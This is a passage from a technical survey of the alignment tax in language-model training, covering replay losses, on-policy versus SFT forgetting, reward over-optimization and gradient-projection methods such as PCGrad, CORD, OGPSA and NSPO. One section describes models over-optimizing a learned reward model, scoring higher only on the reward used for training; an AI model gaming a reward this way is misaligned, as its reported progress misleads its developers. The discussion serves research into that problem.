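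The tests used a 205-million-parameter model pretrained on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and fine-tuned on 10 million tokens of math. The KL penalty led to the least forgetting with both real and generated replay text, and the next-token loss led to only slightly more. By default, each replay batch was a quarter the size of the fine-tuning batch. In contrast, OpenAI and Alibaba both needed far more pretraining data than preference data. The KL penalty's lower noise may explain part of this difference.

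Marek and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing circuits. This chat model still produced text resembling pretraining data, such as a medical abstract or a Python file, when given only the marker that opens a document. A KL penalty on these samples almost eliminated the drop on three knowledge and science benchmarks. The same penalty worked equally well on pretraining data from another model, OLMo 3, but a next-token loss on the OLMo data caused more forgetting than no replay. This is probably because the next-token loss teaches the model a new distribution, while the KL penalty only keeps its predictions close to the old ones. A developer who uses another model's corpus for a PPO-ptx term could therefore make the tax worse.

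The choice of replay loss also affects how much conflict is measured. On self-generated text, the expected KL penalty starts at its minimum, where its gradient is zero, so it can't conflict with the preference gradient until the model has drifted. A next-token loss on web text usually has a nonzero gradient from the start. To test whether the tax comes from a missing signal or from harmful conflict, a developer can add replay with a fixed weight and compare models trained with and without it at the same preference score. If replay eliminates the tax, there is no lost performance left for gradient editing to recover. Marek and colleagues' experiments support the missing-signal explanation, but they used small models and no preference loss.

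### Responses from another source

On-policy training uses responses the current model has just generated, whereas SFT usually uses responses written in advance by people or other models. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for both SFT and GRPO. At equal performance on the new task, GRPO, run without a KL penalty, left scores on six older benchmarks nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them substantially.

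Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in four Llama and Qwen models. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on general-knowledge questions, SFT on a larger model's answers raised its score on that task by 11.1 points but lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 38.5. GRPO raised its score on the trained task by 14.6 points with no loss on the others.

This seems to contradict the idea that next-token training covers everything in its data while reinforcement learning concentrates on a few good responses. Chen and colleagues explain it with a simulation. If the model is a single bell curve, it must move away from the old task to reach the new one, and SFT forgets slightly less than reinforcement learning. If the model has two bell curves, reinforcement learning can move one toward the new task and leave the other on the old task, while SFT also draws probability away from the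 old task. A language model has many peaks like these. But even in the simulation, reinforcement learning starts to forget when the new task is far from anything the model already does.

Both teams attributed the advantage to training on responses the model generates itself. Chen and colleagues found that removing the KL penalty made little difference in most settings, and that a simpler algorithm without GRPO's advantage estimate also caused little forgetting. SFT worked much better when the model generated fresh responses at the start of each pass. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, training only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while SimPO, an offline relative of DPO, behaved like SFT. Part of the tax from DPO may therefore come from training on fixed responses.

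Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on how far the model moves from its starting point, measured as KL divergence on the new task's prompts. This distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in their language models. For the classifier, they also constructed training labels that gave perfect accuracy with the smallest possible KL divergence, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

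Later results support the on-policy advantage better than the KL explanation. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, which means KL divergence accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, with only six data points in each comparison. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the reinforcement learning model kept more of its earlier skill than the SFT model did, despite having a larger KL divergence.

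KL drift and gradient conflict may partly describe the same process. In the image classifier, Shenfeld and colleagues found that the steps with the largest KL change also pointed most strongly in the direction that raises the old task's loss. A useful experiment would keep the loss and the final preference score the same and change only the source of the responses. If the tax falls, better data has prevented damage that a gradient method would otherwise have to repair.

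Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, ran a version of this experiment with SFT. Training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a set of short refusals cut its average reasoning score from 57.8 to 18.5. When the model first rewrote the same examples in its own words, the score fell only to 48.7, and the average safety score was 96.3, compared with 99.5 without rewriting. With another safety dataset, rewriting raised the reasoning score by only 3.4 points, so the source of the wording doesn't fully explain the loss in reasoning.

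On-policy data does not fully protect against the tax either. InstructGPT's plain PPO was on-policy and still lost almost 18 points on SQuADv2. One difference is that it optimized against a learned reward model, whereas Chen et al. and Shenfeld et al. used rewards based on whether answers were correct.

### Too much optimization of the reward

A learned reward model is reliable only near the responses it was trained on. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested this by splitting their preference data in half and training a reward model on each half. They optimized a language model against one reward model and scored its responses with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model's scores were higher, so some of the later improvement appeared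 only in the score used for training.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that the tax rose along with the reward during RLHF. Late training can therefore add to the tax while doing little for real quality. DPO has no separate reward model, but Kim and colleagues' results for Llama show similar diminishing returns. Training on a random 5% of the preference pairs produced more than 80% of the full gain in preference accuracy but only 20% to 39% of the tax. For Qwen, it roughly halved both the gain and the tax.

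A held-out reward model or human raters can distinguish over-optimization from conflict. If the held-out score stalls while benchmark scores fall, the remedy is to stop training earlier or improve the reward. Conflict can even be useful in this case, as it can be in fine-tuning with replay, because the language modeling gradient may oppose a drift toward strange text that scores well only on the training reward model. If the held-out score keeps rising while benchmark scores fall, there may be a real trade-off.

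### Model size and current models

Bai and colleagues found that RLHF lowered average benchmark scores in small models but not in large ones. Without pretraining data mixed into RLHF, their 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved on zero-shot tests and held steady on few-shot tests, a result they called an alignment bonus. They also noted that 52-billion-parameter models had generated the responses in their preference data, so the large models may have benefited from training on familiar text. The multiple-choice format they used for evaluation also helped large models and hurt small ones.

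Larger models also lost less accuracy when the weight was poorly chosen. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on harmlessness in reward-model training from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter model.

Larger models still had an alignment tax, however. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT lost several skills under plain PPO, and Shenfeld and colleagues found the same trade-off in SFT for Qwen models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Marek and colleagues found that larger models forget less, but they compared models with equal pretraining loss, which gives the larger ones more unused capacity.

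The tax persists in recent models, but its size varies. Kim and colleagues found that after DPO on helpfulness, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 9.9 points lower on following precise instructions and 8.6 lower on grade-school math (GSM8K), but only 2.6 lower on general knowledge. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports that stronger alignment lowered Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score from 82.22 to 65.50 while raising its TruthfulQA score from 56.37 to 61.05. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that training on direct refusals lowered the reasoning accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model by 15.16 points. These studies further train open models, so they don't measure how much tax remains after a leading laboratory's full training process.

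To separate the effect of model size from that of gradient conflict, a developer would need to train models of several sizes to the same preference score and measure the noise-corrected cosine between the two objectives' gradients in each. If the tax shrinks as models get larger but the cosine stays the same, reduced conflict does not explain the smaller tax.

### Answers in the wrong form

A benchmark score can fall because the model answers differently, with no loss of skill, as in Yuan's extraction test. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF cut the probability that their models would complete a sentence such as "The CEO was a" with a gendered word by more than a factor of ten. Their bias test compared the probabilities of those words, so they had to rewrite it to avoid results that were mostly noise. The scoring setup alone can change a score by more than the alignment tax does. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct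 scores 84.08 on GSM8K in Kim and colleagues' tests and 60.4 in Xie and colleagues'.

Refusal training can change how a model responds very quickly. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, which suggests that the training activates knowledge already in the model. The short refusals in their main experiment also included brief, fixed reasoning. SFT on them reduced accuracy on a set of competition math problems from 81.4% to 10.2%, compared with 65.6% after training on the rewritten versions. The model plausibly learned to cut its reasoning short, but direct tests would be needed to confirm that it could still solve the problems.

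To check whether a model has lost an ability or only changed how it answers, evaluators can count refusals separately, accept equivalent answers, put solved examples in the prompt, or retrain briefly on the expected format. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a carefully chosen prompt or a little retraining brought back abilities that seemed lost. If the score recovers with such small changes, and the language modeling loss on related text never rose, then protecting that loss from gradient conflict would not have prevented the drop.

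Not all forgetting is superficial, though. Shenfeld and colleagues compared their models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training, so answer format could not affect the result. On a scale where 1 means unchanged, similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT, though both models performed about equally well on the new task.

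## Projecting one gradient against the other

If opposing gradients cause part of the alignment tax, the most direct remedy is to remove the opposing part before the optimizer updates the weights. Projection does this by subtracting from one gradient its component along the other. Methods differ in which gradient they modify and whether they modify it at every step or only when the two conflict.

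### PCGrad

PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", cuts both. With two losses, each training step goes like this:

1. Compute the gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ separately and take their inner product $d = \langle g_1, g_2\rangle$.
2. If $d$ is zero or positive, add the gradients unchanged.
3. If $d$ is negative, subtract from each gradient its component along the other one:

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{d}{\lVert g_2\rVert^2}\,g_2, \qquad g_2' = g_2 - \frac{d}{\lVert g_1\rVert^2}\,g_1$$

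4. Pass the sum $g_1' + g_2'$ to the optimizer.

With more than two tasks, PCGrad takes each gradient in turn and repeats the check against all the others in random order.

In the earlier example, the preference gradient is $(1, 0)$, the language modeling gradient is $(-0.6, 0.8)$ and $\gamma = 1$. Their inner product is −0.6, so PCGrad changes the preference gradient to $(0.64, 0.48)$ and the language modeling gradient to $(0, 0.8)$. These sum to $(0.64, 1.28)$, and both losses fall at a rate of 0.64, compared with 0.4 for the plain sum. But PCGrad's step is exactly 1.6 times the plain sum, $(0.4, 0.8)$, so raising the learning rate by 60% would have had the same effect.

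Yu, Kumar and colleagues tested PCGrad on images and simulated robots. On Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, one network trained with PCGrad learned all 10 tasks in the smaller benchmark and about 70% of the 50 tasks in the larger one. With ordinary joint training, the network learned fewer than half the tasks in either benchmark. Training a separate network for each task eventually matched PCGrad but needed about 2 million more samples on the smaller benchmark and 15 million more on the larger.

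The gains on images were smaller. On the CIFAR-100 dataset, split into 20 tasks, PCGrad reached 71% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for separate networks, and it raised the accuracy of a stronger architecture from 74.7% to 77.5%. Its average error in predicting 40 facial attributes was 8.69%, compared with 8.95% for an earlier multi-task method. Later comparisons with tuned fixed weights were less favorable to PCGrad.

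In the robot experiments, Yu, Kumar and colleagues also tested the direction and length of PCGrad's step separately. Changing only the direction did worse than full PCGrad, and changing only the length did much worse. The direction therefore mattered in these experiments, although changing the task weights also changes the direction of the summed gradient.

### Keeping one gradient whole

Continual learning, in which a network learns tasks one after another, has a one-sided version of the same idea. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, store a few examples from each earlier task. At every step they compute the gradient $g$ of the new task and a reference gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$ on a random batch of stored examples. If the two conflict, they replace $g$ with the nearest vector that does not oppose $g_{\text{ref}}$:

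$$\tilde g = g - \frac{\langle g, g_{\text{ref}}\rangle}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}\, g_{\text{ref}}$$

A-GEM is a less compute-intensive version of GEM, an earlier method that imposes a separate constraint for every old task and solves a small optimization problem when a step would violate one. A-GEM constrains only the average loss across old tasks, so one task can get worse while another improves. With pretraining text, for example, the loss on French could rise as long as the loss on English fell enough. The constraint also prevents an increase in average loss only on the sampled batch, and only for a small step.

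A-GEM never adds $g_{\text{ref}}$ itself to the step, so the old tasks get no training of their own. CORD, the agent-training method of Yu, Wang and colleagues, uses the same projection but adds the protected gradient in full. If $a$ is the protected gradient and $b$ the other one, a conflicting step becomes

$$a + b - \frac{\langle a, b\rangle}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\,a$$

Either objective can take the role of $a$. The table applies each rule to the running example.

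| Rule | Combined gradient | Fall in preference loss | Fall in language modeling loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| PCGrad | (0.64, 1.28) | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| CORD, protecting preferences | (1, 0.8) | 1 | 0.04 |
| CORD, protecting language modeling | (0.04, 1.28) | 0.04 | 1 |
| A-GEM, protecting language modeling | (0.64, 0.48) | 0.64 | 0 |

CORD lets the protected objective make as much progress as it would alone, but here the other objective makes almost no progress. At $\gamma = 0.5$, protecting preferences would make the language modeling loss rise at a rate of 0.28, compared with 0.1 for the plain sum.

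### Projection as a change of weights

Adding PCGrad's two projected gradients and collecting terms gives

$$g_1' + g_2' = \left(1 - \frac{d}{\lVert g_1\rVert^2}\right) g_1 + \left(1 - \frac{d}{\lVert g_2\rVert^2}\right) g_2$$

Since $d$ is negative, both factors are greater than 1. PCGrad's step is therefore a weighted sum of the original gradients, with weights that change at each step. CORD raises only the weight of the protected gradient, and A-GEM gives the reference gradient just enough weight to keep the reference loss from rising. With two losses, each method moves the whole model on a conflicting step in a direction that some positive mixing weight (or zero, for A-GEM with perpendicular gradients) would also produce.

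Guo, Liu and colleagues (2019) published this interpretation of A-GEM in *Improved Schemes for Episodic Memory-based Lifelong Learning*. They noted that A-GEM always gives the new task a weight of 1, no matter how well the network has already learned it, and proposed setting the weights based on the current losses instead. The better of their two versions beat the previous best result by 2% on one sequence of image tasks and about 5% on another. So in these small networks, projection did not produce the best weights available.

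For a preference loss mixed with $\gamma$ times a language modeling loss, write $c$ for the inner product of the two unweighted gradients. On a conflicting step, PCGrad replaces $\gamma$ with an effective mixing weight of

$$\gamma_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\gamma + |c|/\lVert g_{\text{LM}}\rVert^2}{1 + \gamma\,|c|/\lVert g_{\text{pref}}\rVert^2}$$

In the running example, the effective weight is $(\gamma + 0.6)/(1 + 0.6\gamma)$. A $\gamma$ of 0.1 gives 0.66, and a $\gamma$ of 10 gives 1.51. The effective weight always lies between 0.6 and 1.67, the range where both losses fall. PCGrad can therefore compensate for a badly chosen $\gamma$. But it also gives developers less control over the trade-off, because a hundredfold change in $\gamma$ moves the effective weight by a factor of only 2.3.

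PCGrad shifts the balance between the two gradients mostly because their lengths differ. The factor on $g_1$ is $1 + |\cos\phi|\,\lVert g_2\rVert/\lVert g_1\rVert$, where $\phi$ is the angle between the gradients. If the gradients are equally long, both factors are the same and only the length of the step changes. If one is ten times longer and the cosine is −0.6, the short gradient's weight rises to 7 and the long one's to 1.06. Tuning $\gamma$ can correct the same imbalance if the imbalance is reasonably stable during training.

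PCGrad changes very little when the gradients are almost perpendicular, as they were in most of the measurements on language models. For two gradients of equal length with a cosine of −0.007, the strongest average conflict in Bhandari and colleagues' DPO runs, PCGrad would make the step 0.7% longer.

Projection can also change where training ends. Yu, Kumar and colleagues prove that, for convex losses and a small enough learning rate, PCGrad reaches either the minimum of the summed loss or a point where the two gradients have exactly opposite directions. At such a point each projected gradient is zero, so training stops, even if one original gradient is much longer than the other.

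The earlier toy problem shows why this could matter after pretraining. Suppose the preference loss pulls toward $(1, 0)$ and the language modeling loss pulls toward $(-1, 0)$, where the pretrained model starts. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step takes the model to $(-0.8, 0)$. The gradients are now exactly opposed, so PCGrad stops there regardless of $\gamma$. A fixed $\gamma$ of 1 would take the model on to $(0, 0)$. CORD, also regardless of $\gamma$, would take it to $(1, 0)$ if it protected preferences and back to $(-1, 0)$ if it protected language modeling. Real gradients are noisy and higher-dimensional, so they are very unlikely to be exactly opposed, and Yu, Kumar and colleagues saw no stalling like this in their experiments.

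A constant mixing weight can't reproduce a projected run exactly, because with projection the effective weight depends on each batch's gradients. Whether varying the weight this way helps depends on how much of the variation reflects real changes in the objectives and how much is sampling noise.

The equivalence also fails if a method projects different parts of the network separately, since each part then has its own weights. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied PCGrad within each module of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B while training them with reinforcement learning on math, general chat and instruction following. Average scores were 4.3 and 4.5 points higher than with ordinary mixed training, and the modular version also outperformed PCGrad applied to the whole model.

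Cai and colleagues also trained without projection on three different mixtures of math and chat data. Even with 90% math, the Qwen model did worse at math than one trained on math alone. Three mixtures make a coarse sweep, and changing the proportions of data is not quite the same as changing the loss weights, but this is still better evidence for projection than a comparison with a single mixture. All the objectives were rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how projection would handle a loss on pretraining text.

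### CORD in language-model agents

Yu, Wang and colleagues tested CORD on three existing recipes that add a distillation loss to GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 150 iterations on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and on the WebShop online store. CORD left the reinforcement learning gradient unchanged and projected the distillation gradient only when the two conflicted. The table gives success rates in percent, with each recipe's distillation weight in parentheses.

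| Recipe | ALFWorld, plain sum | ALFWorld, CORD | WebShop, plain sum | WebShop, CORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 71.3 | – | 59.2 | – |
| Skill-SD (0.001) | 76.4 | 77.9 | 55.8 | 59.4 |
| GRPO+OPSD (0.005) | 65.0 | 80.9 | 64.8 | 64.5 |
| SDAR (0.01) | 73.8 | 77.7 | 60.7 | 64.6 |

CORD improved all three recipes on ALFWorld, by 1.5, 15.9 and 3.9 points, and two of the three on WebShop. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised ALFWorld success by 7.5 and 7.9 points in the two recipes tested. On WebShop, the same model gained 2.9 points with one recipe and lost 1.8 with the other.

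Each result comes from one training seed, and the reported spread covers only repeated evaluations of the same trained model. Even against that noise alone, the ALFWorld gains of 1.5 and 3.9 points were not statistically significant ($p$ = 0.32 and 0.12). The variation between training runs may be much larger. Two of the paper's WebShop results use the same loss, weight, protection and projection rule but come from separate collections of checkpoints, and they differ by 6.3 points (61.85% and 55.55%), more than any WebShop gain in the table.

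The baselines did not have tuned weights either, because Yu, Wang and colleagues took each weight from the existing recipe. For the Skill-SD loss on WebShop, they trained without projection at only two weights, which gave 55.75% and 56.75%. GRPO alone, equivalent to a weight of zero, gave 59.2%, so a sweep that included zero would have found a better baseline. CORD's gain in this setting brings the recipe back to roughly its score without distillation.

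The 15.9-point gain has a different problem, which is that the teacher's scores drop out of the gradient in the GRPO+OPSD implementation. The added term therefore only raises the probability of the tokens the model sampled, so Yu, Wang and colleagues left this recipe out of their 7-billion-parameter tests. On ALFWorld, adding the term lowered success from 71.3% to 65.0%. CORD may have limited the damage from an unhelpful loss, but that alone would not explain why it scored well above GRPO.

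The corrections were also tiny in at least some of these settings. In later ALFWorld runs with the SDAR loss, the weighted distillation gradient was typically about 1% as long as the reinforcement learning gradient, so protecting reinforcement learning could change a typical step by little more than 1%. In a separate test on a conflicting WebShop batch, at a weight of 0.001, one update with that protection gave the same token probabilities as the plain sum, to the precision measured. Over 150 iterations, both these small differences and random ones can build up.

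Yu, Wang and colleagues also varied which objective was protected and when the gradient was projected, and compared these variants with PCGrad. The table shows WebShop success rates (%) with the Skill-SD loss. "Always" means the method removes the shared component even when the gradients agree.

| Rule | Weight 0.001 | Weight 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| No projection | 55.75 | 56.75 |
| Protect reinforcement learning, on conflict | 59.35 | 61.85 |
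| Protect reinforcement learning, always | 62.65 | 61.25 |
| Protect distillation, on conflict | 58.35 | 61.90 |
| Protect distillation, always | 38.90 | 62.10 |
| PCGrad | 63.10 | 58.85 |

Nine of the ten projected runs beat both unprojected ones, which is the best evidence here that projection helped. It's less clear that it helped by removing conflict. When the reinforcement learning gradient was protected and the weight was 0.001, projecting at every step did better than projecting only on conflict, even though it also discards the helpful part of the distillation gradient. PCGrad had the best score at one weight and the lowest of any projected run at the other.

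The 38.90% result is hard to explain by the rule alone. When distillation is the protected objective, the size of the correction to the reinforcement learning gradient does not depend on the distillation weight. Yet success was 23 points higher with a weight of 0.005 than with 0.001. The larger distillation term may have caused the improvement, or the lower-scoring run may have gone badly by chance.

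Another test ran five more rounds of ALFWorld training from a shared checkpoint. With 32 responses per batch, protecting the reinforcement learning gradient gave 57.46% success, compared with 52.52% for the plain sum of the two gradients. With 128 responses, the plain sum reached 61.81% and beat both forms of protection. Larger batches also meant fewer updates, but the pattern fits OpenAI's experience with PPO-ptx, where a more accurate gradient estimate removed some of the apparent conflict.

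CORD needs both gradients separately, so it can't run a single backward pass on the summed loss. In timing tests, this made the model-update stage take 1.78 times as long. Generating responses takes up most of each iteration, so Yu, Wang and colleagues estimate that a whole iteration would take 1.20 to 1.21 times as long. PPO-ptx already computes its two gradients separately, so projection would mainly require extra memory for a second gradient and arithmetic to combine the two.

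### Combining SFT with reinforcement learning

*GTA* trains a text classifier that writes a guess, then some reasoning, then an answer. SFT trains the guess, and reinforcement learning trains the rest. When their gradients conflict, *GTA* drops the SFT loss, which protects reinforcement learning more bluntly than projection would. In the running example, if the language modeling loss took the place of the SFT loss, it would rise at a rate of 0.6 under this rule, whereas under CORD it would fall at a rate of 0.04.

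The method beat SFT alone by 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points in accuracy across four datasets and three models. Both losses had a weight of 1. The only ablation trained the guess with reinforcement learning as well, which lowered accuracy on a movie-review dataset from 61.58% to 57.42%. This result supports training the guess with SFT but does not test the gradient rule.

*CGL* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test. They trained agents to operate phone apps, one category of apps after another, and measured the share of steps the agent got right across all seven categories. They used GRPO throughout and added SFT on a correct demonstration when none of the model's own attempts earned full reward. When the two gradients conflict, CGL projects the SFT gradient and leaves the GRPO gradient unchanged, as CORD does in its main experiments.

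Adding projection raised accuracy for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 81.90% to 82.10%. When the SFT weight already varied with the model's uncertainty, projection raised accuracy from 82.23% to 82.33%. Changing only the order of the app categories moved the full method's score between 82.33% and 82.61%, so gains of 0.20 and 0.10 points are weak evidence that projection helps.

Yao and colleagues also compared three fixed SFT weights. Weights of 1, 0.2 and 0.01 gave 81.62%, 81.58% and 81.90%, and the full method gave 82.33%. The smallest weight did best of the three, so the sweep may have missed a better value nearby. GRPO with no SFT scored 81.53%, so even the full method gained only 0.8 points from combining the losses.

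CGL protects the GRPO gradient because reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT. But that gradient is computed on the new apps, and training uses no data from the old ones. Apart from GRPO's KL penalty, nothing in that gradient measures whether the agent is losing earlier skills. PPO-ptx gives developers a better gradient to protect, because its pretraining gradient directly measures part of the loss of skill.

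GTA, CGL and CORD's main experiments all protect reinforcement learning. To lower the alignment tax, a developer would more naturally protect the language modeling gradient. CORD's combined gradient on a conflicting step would then be

$$g_{\text{pref}} + \left(\gamma + \frac{|c|}{\lVert g_{\text{LM}}\rVert^2}\right) g_{\text{LM}}$$

which is the PPO-ptx gradient with a larger mixing weight. A fair test would record the average effective weight over the projected run, train again with that value as a constant $\gamma$, and compare the two models' benchmark scores at the same preference score. If they matched, the benefit would have come from the larger weight, and the developer could skip the projection.

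## Keeping updates out of directions that general skills use

Replay requires training on general data, which takes time and competes with the preference loss at each step. Several methods instead use general data only to identify the directions in parameter space that general skills depend on, then remove those directions from every preference or safety update.

### From stored examples to stored directions

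The idea comes from continual learning. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, kept a few examples from each earlier task. They argued that a network trained on such a small store would overfit to it, so their method, GEM, uses the stored examples only to set limits. If $g$ is the new task's gradient and $g_k$ the gradient on the stored examples of old task $k$, GEM updates the network with the vector $\tilde g$ nearest to $g$ that satisfies

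$$\langle \tilde g, g_k\rangle \ge 0 \quad \text{for every old task } k$$

GEM assumes that each loss is nearly linear over one step and that the stored examples represent the old tasks well. In a test with 20 digit-recognition tasks, each using a different rotation angle, ordinary training on one task after another ended with an average accuracy of 53%. GEM reached 86%, slightly more than the 83% from training on all the tasks shuffled together. Storing more examples improved GEM's accuracy on CIFAR-100 images, also split into 20 tasks, from 48.7% with 200 examples to 65.4% with 5,120.

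The overfitting argument against replay is weaker for language models, because a developer with a pretraining corpus can draw fresh text at every step, as PPO-ptx does. Constraints are then worth using only if they need fewer resources than replay or give a better trade-off between preference optimization and language modeling.

GPM (gradient projection memory), which Gobinda Saha and two colleagues proposed in 2021, stores directions instead of examples. After each task, it records the activations that enter each layer, finds their main directions, and keeps later gradients perpendicular to them. Among recent methods for language models, OGPSA derives the directions to avoid from gradients, while NSPO derives them from activations, as GPM does.

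### OGPSA step by step

Sun, Zhang and colleagues designed OGPSA (orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment) to work with either SFT or DPO:

1. Choose a small dataset for each skill to protect. They used 200 UltraFeedback samples for helpfulness and 200 samples for truthfulness from HaluEval, a set of questions with correct and hallucinated answers.
2. Every $K$ steps, compute the gradient of the loss on each dataset. $K$ was 30 for SFT and 5 for DPO.
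3. Turn these gradients into perpendicular vectors $u_1, \dots, u_m$ of length 1. The Gram–Schmidt procedure does this by subtracting from each gradient its components along the vectors already in the set, then rescaling what is left. If almost nothing is left, drop that gradient.
4. At every training step, compute the safety gradient $g_s$ and remove its components along all the vectors:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \sum_{j=1}^{m} \langle g_s, u_j\rangle\, u_j$$

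5. Update the model with $\tilde g_s$.

A small step along $-\tilde g_s$ is perpendicular to every reference gradient, so to first order it leaves all the reference losses unchanged. Sun, Zhang and colleagues prove that this direction also lowers the safety loss faster than any other direction with this property. They say the guarantee is local and covers only the chosen losses, not benchmark scores.

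GEM lets the old losses fall, but OGPSA prevents the reference loss from either rising or falling. Suppose the safety gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the reference gradient is $(0.6, 0.8)$. A plain safety step would also lower the reference loss, at a rate of 0.6. OGPSA changes the gradient to $(0.64, -0.48)$, which holds the reference loss flat and slows progress on safety from 1 to 0.64. In effect, it gives the reference data a mixing weight of −0.6, which cancels an improvement that a developer would probably want to keep.

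If the gradients are nearly perpendicular, the projection barely changes the update. Removing a component with a cosine of 0.1 shortens the gradient by 0.5%, and OGPSA removes only two directions out of several billion. Sun, Zhang and colleagues don't report how much of each gradient the projection removed, a figure that would help show whether the projection can explain their results.

### What the reported gains consist of

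The training set had 10,000 harmful requests from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, with refusals by GPT-4o mini as the preferred responses. The main measure, "average gain", is the mean relative change from the starting model's scores on four safety benchmarks and six general ones. After SFT followed by DPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 33.98% with plain training and 42.74% with OGPSA. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 19.74% and 32.98%, respectively. A replay baseline that mixed in 10,000 UltraFeedback samples gained 18.99% on Qwen and 16.82% on Llama.

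A mean of relative changes is heavily influenced by benchmarks with low starting scores. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Qwen started at 3.33%, fell to 0.53% with plain training and reached 3.03% with OGPSA. That difference of 2.5 percentage points accounts for 7.5 points of OGPSA's 8.8-point lead over plain training on Qwen. On Llama, OGPSA leads only because of SimpleQA. Without it, plain training would average 31.4% and OGPSA 28.6%.

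Ordinary averages of the scores are easier to interpret:

| Training | Qwen, safety | Qwen, general | Llama, safety | Llama, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.8 | 56.9 | 62.7 | 49.3 |
| SFT then DPO | 88.4 | 51.8 | 79.7 | 43.1 |
| With UltraFeedback mixed in | 73.7 | 54.1 | 69.2 | 48.0 |
| With OGPSA | 87.8 | 55.0 | 80.0 | 47.9 |

These averages are stronger evidence for OGPSA than the headline figures. The method matched plain training on safety and recovered 3.2 of the 5.1 points lost on general skills with Qwen, and 4.9 of the 6.3 lost with Llama.

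The comparison with mixing is less convincing. Mixing protected general skills about as well as OGPSA on Llama and a point less well on Qwen, but the models trained with it refused less often. On Qwen, the four safety benchmarks account for almost the entire gap in average gain between the two methods. The result is therefore weak evidence of which method preserves skills better, though it does show that this particular mixture weakened the safety training.

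The appendix varies OGPSA's refresh interval, reference data and sample size, but not the baseline's mixing proportions or weight. The baseline's mixture had equal numbers of safety and general samples, but the general samples were much longer. The SFT run processed 3.97 million tokens without them and 25.21 million with them, so they made up 84% of the text. If the loss averaged over all the tokens in a batch, the effective mixing weight was closer to 5 than to 1. A smaller share of general data would probably have restored many of the refusals, though it is unknown how much general skills would have suffered.

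The choice of data also weakened the baseline. UltraFeedback's answers come from a variety of other models, so training on them is not strictly replay. After SFT on the mixture, Qwen's score for following precise instructions (IFEval) fell from 64.33 to 53.42, below the 57.30 it got from safety data alone. Its score on hard science questions (GPQA) fell from 34.18 to 23.57, while safety data alone caused no drop. The added data evidently caused some of the decline it was meant to prevent. Marek and colleagues saw something similar when they applied a next-token loss to another model's corpus. Unlike PPO-ptx, none of the runs used pretraining text.

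OGPSA took less time than this baseline. SFT took 1 hour 49 minutes alone, 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA's projection and 4 hours 5 minutes with mixing. At these rates, mixing in about 5,000 samples would have taken as long as OGPSA. Sun, Zhang and colleagues list stronger baselines with matched compute as future work.

The paper also compares OGPSA with GPM, using SFT on Qwen. OGPSA had the higher average gain, 39.06% against 32.64%, but its lead again depends on SimpleQA. On the other nine benchmarks, GPM had the higher average gain, 43.8% against 42.5%. The paper has no error bars, and some scores look noisy. For example, when the number of reference samples per skill varied from 50 to 200, IFEval after DPO moved between 61.18 and 64.33 with no trend.

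After DPO on Qwen, OGPSA raised the score on StrongReject, which tests resistance to disguised harmful requests, from 63.60 to 72.64. Refreshing the directions every two steps instead of five raised it to 80.59. In theory, removing part of the safety gradient should slow safety training for a small step, so some other effect must be involved. On Llama, the StrongReject score fell from 97.66 to 85.89.

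### NSPO and the null space

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect the activations that general text produces. A linear layer multiplies each input vector $k$ by a weight matrix $W$. If training changes the matrix by $\Delta$, the output changes by $\Delta k$. An update with $\Delta k = 0$ for every input that general text produces would leave the layer's treatment of that text exactly as it was. NSPO looks for such updates:

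1. Run 1,000 samples of general instructions, math and code through the starting model, and collect the inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix $K$.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of $KK^\top$. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the general inputs use that direction.
3. Discard every eigenvector whose eigenvalue is above 0.0005, and put the rest in a matrix $\hat U$.
4. During GRPO, project each layer's gradient before the update:

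$$\tilde\nabla_W = \nabla_W\, \hat U \hat U^\top$$

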